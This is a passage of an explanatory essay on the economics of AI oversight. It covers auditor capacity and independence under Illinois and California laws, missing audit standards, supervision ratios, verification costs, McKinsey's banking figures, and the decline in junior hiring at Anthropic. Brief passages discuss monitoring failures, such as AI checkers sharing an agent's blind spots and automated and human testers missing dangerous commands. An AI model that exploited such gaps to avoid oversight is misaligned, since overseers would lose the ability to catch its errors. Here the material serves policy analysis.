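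Auditing deployments is a far bigger problem. At 100 hours each, 100,000 configured systems would take 10 million hours to audit, or a year's work for 5,000 people, equal to 40% of the British assurance workforce in the 2024 count. A million systems would need 50,000 people, about four times that workforce. Regulators would have to limit outside audits to the riskiest deployments, and most deployers would have to check their own systems.

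Auditors can save some time by having AI read transcripts and logs, as METR did, and the supply of skilled people could also grow by 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois requirement's delayed start gives the field about a year and a half to develop expertise. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. A legal requirement may create one, since few firms will train auditors before they have clients. New York City's experience is a warning, because its law also created a market for auditors, but few employers published the auditors' work.

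### When the company under audit pays

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. Illinois and California forbid paying auditors based on the audit's result, and Illinois also forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Neither rule stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more agreeable one.

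Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001, and it earned about as much from advising Enron as from auditing it. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, listed American companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, audit firms are barred from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and a public board inspects the firms' work.

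The AI schemes adopt some of these safeguards. The Accord requires an independent board committee to receive the auditor's reports but doesn't give it the power to choose the auditor. California can remove auditors from its register, but it relies partly on people reporting misconduct. The Illinois law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a developer could also hire its auditor as a consultant, and nobody is specifically assigned to inspect the auditors' work.

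Illinois could go further by assigning auditors to developers and paying the auditors from a common fund. It already charges developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so it has a way to collect the money. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, though the state would need enough expertise to choose auditors well.

### Missing standards and changing models

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for judging whether a developer has controlled a catastrophic risk. In committee, one critic of an early version objected that it did not restrict who could become an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators then added requirements for auditors' competence and for the contents of the audit report. TechNet, a technology industry group, still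 objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards.

An auditor can settle some matters without a detailed standard, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised before releasing a model. Deciding whether those tests were good enough is much harder. Two competent auditors may disagree, and a developer could then hire the one whose opinion suits it. Waiting for complete standards would also have a drawback, because auditors learn what to measure partly by conducting audits. In the meantime, the assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* would let readers distinguish a brief outside test from a long investigation.

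Local Law 144 specifies exactly which ratio to calculate, but an employer can still comply without learning whether its software chooses suitable people or discriminates against older applicants.

Models also change too quickly for annual audits to keep up. If a developer releases a new version every two months and an audit takes three months, the report on one version comes out after the next version does. An audit of procedures stays relevant longer, because the auditor can check how the company tested every version it released that year. Illinois also requires developers to publish a risk assessment for each new or substantially modified model, which the next auditor can check.

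*Frontier AI Auditing* includes continuous monitoring in its more demanding levels. This would catch some changes as they happen, but it would also make auditing a permanent task instead of an annual one. One full-time evaluator at each of ten developers would amount to only ten working years per year. Teams of five, which could cover more of each company, would amount to 50, double the 25 estimated for the annual audits.

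## Whether supervising AI keeps human labour necessary

Even a yearly audit of a million AI deployments would employ only about 50,000 people. Controlling AI within ordinary jobs could provide far more work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. Whether this keeps most people in work depends on how many systems one person can control and whether AI takes over that task too.

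### The factory comparison

Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs involved manual labour. Machines took over much of it, and factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots, manage quality checks and respond to breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect thinking work to change in the same way. They also expect people to spend more time specifying tasks, because it is hard to say exactly what one wants, as people who hire outside firms to write software find.

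The control they have in mind includes monitoring, audits, automatic stops and limits on what a system can access. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, which they expect would either become a formality or lose out to cheaper, less safe competitors. They think companies will pay for most of this control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is Cruise, which took more risks with its driverless cars than Waymo did, lost its licence and closed.

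The prediction covers AI far more advanced than today's, but not "superintelligent" AI, an idea that Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent. It also concerns the share of jobs, not their number. A company where 10 of 100 employees control machines could shrink to 40 employees, 20 of whom control machines. The share would rise from 10% to 50%, but 60 jobs would disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people will move to tasks that AI cannot yet do, including some that don't exist today, but that work is separate from supervision.

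### How fast the supervision ratio can rise

The number of supervisors on duty equals the number of systems running divided by the supervision ratio, which is the number of systems per supervisor. Supervision jobs therefore grow only if the number of systems grows faster than the ratio. If the number of systems grows tenfold, for example, the number of jobs doubles when the ratio grows fivefold and halves when it grows twentyfold.

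Supervising AI may or may not keep human labour necessary. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the number of running agents kept pace, the number of agents each person supervises would also have to rise 4.6-fold in a year to keep the number of supervisors constant. A large cut in false alarms could achieve that for people who review alerts, but it would do little for an engineer who has to judge each result.

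New supervision jobs may still be far too few to replace the jobs that AI takes over. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 clerks with agents, each agent does one clerk's work, and one supervisor can handle 50 agents. The company then needs 20 supervisors. It would have to do 50 times as much work to employ 1,000 people again.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has used a similar argument to explain how people might stay employed. Fortune (2026) reports that in May he described workers who do only the last 10% of a job, spend their whole day on that part and become ten times as productive. But employment stays level only if customers want ten times as much of what these workers produce. A month later, Amodei argued that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

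### Cheap execution and costly checking

Economists have a stronger argument for the value of human checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes it cheap to carry out tasks, growth will depend on how much of the output people can verify. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) They compare two costs for each task. In words, their formulas are:

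cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result was right. It ranges from milliseconds for an error a compiler catches to years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often predict an outcome without waiting for it, but experts also earn more. If a checker with twice the experience takes half as long but is paid three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

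A company automates a task if doing so costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than the task's safety budget. These two conditions create four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: agents work and people check them | Runaway Risk Zone: agents work without an affordable check |
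| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone: people work and others can check them | Pure Tacit Zone: people do work that is hard to check |

More computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate but doesn't directly change the cost of verifying them, so more tasks move into the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is cheap to automate but costly to verify. In the model, an agent's work adds to output only if people can verify it, so experienced checkers become the scarce input.

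Catalini and colleagues think the supply of these checkers will also shrink. They describe a "missing junior loop", in which automating routine work removes the training that teaches junior staff to recognise mistakes. Experts, meanwhile, help to replace themselves by turning their knowledge into training data for AI. Using AI to verify AI may only create false confidence, because the checker can share the agent's blind spots. Claude Code's automated check and Anthropic's paid testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands, which suggests that shared blind spots are a problem even when the second checker is a person.

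### Whether human checking can scale

The conclusion that human verification cannot keep up depends partly on how Catalini and colleagues define verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes a test for it, they count it as execution instead. Verification is therefore human by definition, because it excludes any check that a machine can perform. The definition doesn't show how much work remains for humans or how many people it would employ.

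Recent experience suggests that the work left to people can shrink quickly. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading work without making the screening less reliable. When Claude translated Bun's code, existing tests did most of the checking. Estimating an error rate by sampling also takes no more checks as output grows.

These methods work best when someone can establish the right answer fairly soon. A bank that uses an agent to approve three-year loans can read a sample of the decisions today, but it won't know for some time how many borrowers will default. By then the agent may have approved many more loans. The assumption that checking remains scarce is much more plausible when outcomes are slow or disputed.

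Catalini and colleagues accept that human capacity can grow. They suggest software that condenses an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can review quickly, AI simulations for practice, and systems that switch to cautious behaviour when oversight fails. The assumption is therefore best read as a claim about human time without such help.

Even if human checking remains scarce, companies may not employ more checkers. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to run unverified agents when the companies keep the profits and other people bear much of the harm. The company that He and colleagues studied already merged many more changes without human review, and its revert rate did not rise. Unverified output can evidently be useful, although the model assigns it no value.

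Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that the market will reward control holds best when the deployer pays for its own failures. It holds less well when others bear the harm, such as when a stalled driverless taxi delays an ambulance or an AI agent enters another organisation's database. Catalini and colleagues want the law to make deployers liable for such harm. Liability would give companies a reason to pay for more oversight, but they could respond with better software or insurance as well as with more staff.

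### If oversight becomes automated too

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyses an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. Restrepo, a Yale economist who serves on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions. Growth can continue without more of what he calls supplementary work, which might include hospitality, design, customer support and the work of courts.

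Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, since growth would otherwise stall at the amount that people can do. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace human skills)

where A is the output from one unit of computing power. People can still work, but a worker earns only what it would cost to have a computer do the same job. A supervisor whose hour of checking could be reproduced with $5 of computing could earn no more than $5 for it. As computing power grows without limit, labour's share of total income approaches zero. Total wages are nevertheless at least as high as before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

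In this economy, supervision doesn't protect wages. If growth requires more oversight, oversight is a bottleneck and computers are used to do it. Otherwise, people may keep the work, but the cost of automating it limits their pay.

Restrepo reaches this result by assuming that AI needs no human guidance and that computers can replace every human skill at a finite cost. Catalini and colleagues reply that people "will indeed be missed", because output that nobody has verified can't be trusted. Suppose they are right and only people can do the last 1% of every job, at a fixed speed. Output could then grow at most a hundredfold before everyone was spending all their time on that 1%. If demand grew as much, nobody would need to be out of work. If computers can learn to do the last 1%, this limit no longer applies and wages lose the protection it gave them.

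Restrepo's limit is still some way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, 8 billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. At the recent growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year, computers would take nine to 13 years to catch up. But estimates for the brain are unreliable, and growth may slow.

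### Necessity, law and preference

Employers may keep a person because the work needs one, the law requires one, or customers want one. Better AI would affect jobs kept for each of these reasons differently.

People have to do the work that no system can do well enough. For example, a person often still has to decide what a vague request means. These jobs last only until a system can do them reliably at a lower cost.

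The law can still require human review after that point. In Medicare's WISeR experiment, a clinician must review every refusal, even if the software rarely makes a mistake. But a rule that sets no minimum review time may create very little work if doctors sign refusals as quickly as Cigna's reportedly did. Legislators can also drop the requirement, and if reviewers almost always agree with the software, companies have a reason to ask them to.

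Customers may prefer a human therapist, waiter or musician even when a machine is just as good. Restrepo doubts that this preference would always last if the machine were much better, and asks whether parents would refuse a far superior AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". Where the preference does last, it mostly protects the jobs of people who provide the service themselves, such as concert pianists, rather than the jobs of people who supervise AI.

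Some customers want a person to be responsible for an AI system's work, but accepting responsibility takes far less time than checking the work. An insurer could cover the losses caused by a thousand agents with a few employees, as long as it had enough capital and could estimate how often the agents fail.

### What oversight costs in a bank

The figure that best supports the importance of supervisors comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose *Where AI agents pay off* reports that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent performing a customer-service task in banking. Tokens often account for only 20% to 25%. Risk experts and specialists in the relevant field tend to do the checking, and McKinsey expects them to review 10% to 20% of the agents' runs when a bank takes on new customers.

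The figure describes one kind of agent, and McKinsey says that tokens cost much more in tasks such as writing code. The figure also leaves out fixed costs, including the pay of the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and it doesn't say how many banks the estimate is based on.

Oversight can make up most of the cost even when it takes little work. If tokens became 90% cheaper, oversight would rise from 75% to about 97% of the variable cost with no extra hours of checking. If the bank then halved the hours spent checking, the share would still be about 94%.

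Total human work can fall even when people supervise the agents, as in McKinsey's own example of a bank opening accounts. Two to four teams of people still oversee the five to seven agents that open an account, but the total cost per customer can drop from $50–150 to $10–30. If people account for the same share of the cost before and after, spending on them falls by 80% per customer, and the bank would need five times as many new customers to spend as much on people as before. It would need even more if labour made up a larger share of the cost before, as it probably did.

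Cheaper supervision may lead the bank to use more agents. If oversight is 75% of the variable cost and the bank doubles the supervision ratio, each run becomes 37.5% cheaper. That price cut would have to double the number of runs for the bank to need as many supervisors as before. This might happen with personal financial advice, which many people cannot afford today, but it is unlikely with account openings, since most people need only a few bank accounts.

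McKinsey expects predictable tasks with few legal requirements to need less oversight as agents improve. In its *Banking and AI*, partner Saptarshi Ganguly predicts that people will oversee agents in banking at first, but that human involvement will "decrease significantly" over time. On this view, much of today's supervision is needed only while the technology is being introduced.

### Junior hiring at Anthropic

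Anthropic is an early test of what happens when experienced staff direct AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that in an April survey, 20% of employees said their job had changed from doing tasks to "managing Claudes". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, a product design team that used to write short texts for the company's website moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude after AI took over the writing. These examples fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction well.

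New entrants have had less success. After early 2025, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. About a third of managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

But these percentages don't show that Anthropic employs fewer juniors. NDTV notes that the company tripled in size in a year and that technical hiring still grew. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors doubled even as their share fell from 21% to 14%. The number of junior hires could also have held steady if total technical hiring had tripled. The fall in share shows that Anthropic's growth favoured experienced people, perhaps partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

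In 2024, hiring managers mentioned candidates' experience with AI tools in about 5% of assessments for technical jobs and 7% for other jobs. By 2026, those rates had risen to roughly 15% and 28%. Managers now also give more weight to autonomy and judgement, which are harder to demonstrate without a previous job.

Anthropic tries to move employees whose work disappears into other roles. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* quotes the study's researchers as warning that such protections for existing staff "will not benefit those not hired to begin with". The researchers also caution that many of Anthropic's practices would not work across the whole economy.

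### Young workers and the wider labour market

Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI so far on the US labour market as a whole. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. According to TechInformed, an earlier study by McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, but it did find tentative evidence that employers had slowed hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those jobs.

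Stanford researchers report a larger effect for the same age group. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

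Remote work could explain part of this gap. Jobs that AI can do are usually computer work, so people can often do them from home. Juniors learn less easily from colleagues they rarely meet, so an employer with a remote team may prefer people who need little training. If so, hiring of young programmers could have fallen even without AI.

The 2025 study offers some evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace work, while employment was stable or growing where they mainly use it to assist their own judgement. Remote work alone would not obviously produce that difference. However, tasks with clear instructions may be easier both to automate and to do from home, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A better test would compare young people in jobs that are equally remote but differ in AI use.

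None of these studies counts supervision jobs, so they can't show whether such jobs are replacing the ones that young people lose. Job advertisements for AI governance are also a poor guide. The 160 federal postings that Brookings counted covered any full-time job that explicitly required AI expertise, which is a broader category than governance. Most people who oversee AI also do so within another occupation. The Anthropic employees who now manage instances of Claude are still engineers or designers, and a bank's risk expert who begins to review AI agents doesn't need a new job title.

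### Pay and training

For the same reason, little is known about what supervisors earn. Some are specialists, such as radiologists and senior engineers, whose pay reflects years of experience. Others, such as Waymo's remote assistants, follow a narrower procedure that an employer can teach, and about half of those assistants work in the Philippines. Supervision done over the internet can move to countries with lower wages, so supervision jobs can grow in number without adding any in the country that uses the AI.

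Catalini and colleagues expect experienced checkers to gain as verification becomes scarce. Restrepo expects their pay to rise only until a computer can do the same checking more cheaply. Both could be right at different times, so a student choosing a career in oversight has to guess how long the high pay will last.

A shortage of trained people would appear slowly. Consider a profession of 3,000 experts who each work for 30 years after ten years of training. About 100 retire each year, and 100 trainees replace them. If employers take on only a third as many beginners, the number of experts doesn't change for ten years, because earlier trainees are still qualifying. It then falls by 67 a year and eventually settles at 1,000. Beginners hired once the shortage is obvious would need another ten years to qualify.

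The profession might need only 1,000 experts by then if each could supervise three times as much work, but nobody knows this in advance. Skills may also fade among experts already in the job. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and some worried about losing deeper technical skills or becoming less able to supervise AI.

People can be trained without routine work, but the training has to be deliberate. Catalini and colleagues propose giving people time for practice whose main purpose is learning, much as law students argue mock trials. A trainee reviewer could work through past cases with known mistakes, and the employer could see how many the trainee catches. Robotic surgery shows the risk of leaving training to chance. According to research by Matthew Beane, cited by Catalini and colleagues, once surgeons began to operate through robots, trainees had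 to acquire essential skills outside the normal training route, through "shadow learning".

Employers have a weak incentive to pay for such practice, because a supervisor they train may leave for a competitor. A company such as Anthropic can fill senior posts with people trained elsewhere, but the supply will shrink if every company does the same. Governments could share the cost, as the United States does for doctors through Medicare payments to teaching hospitals.
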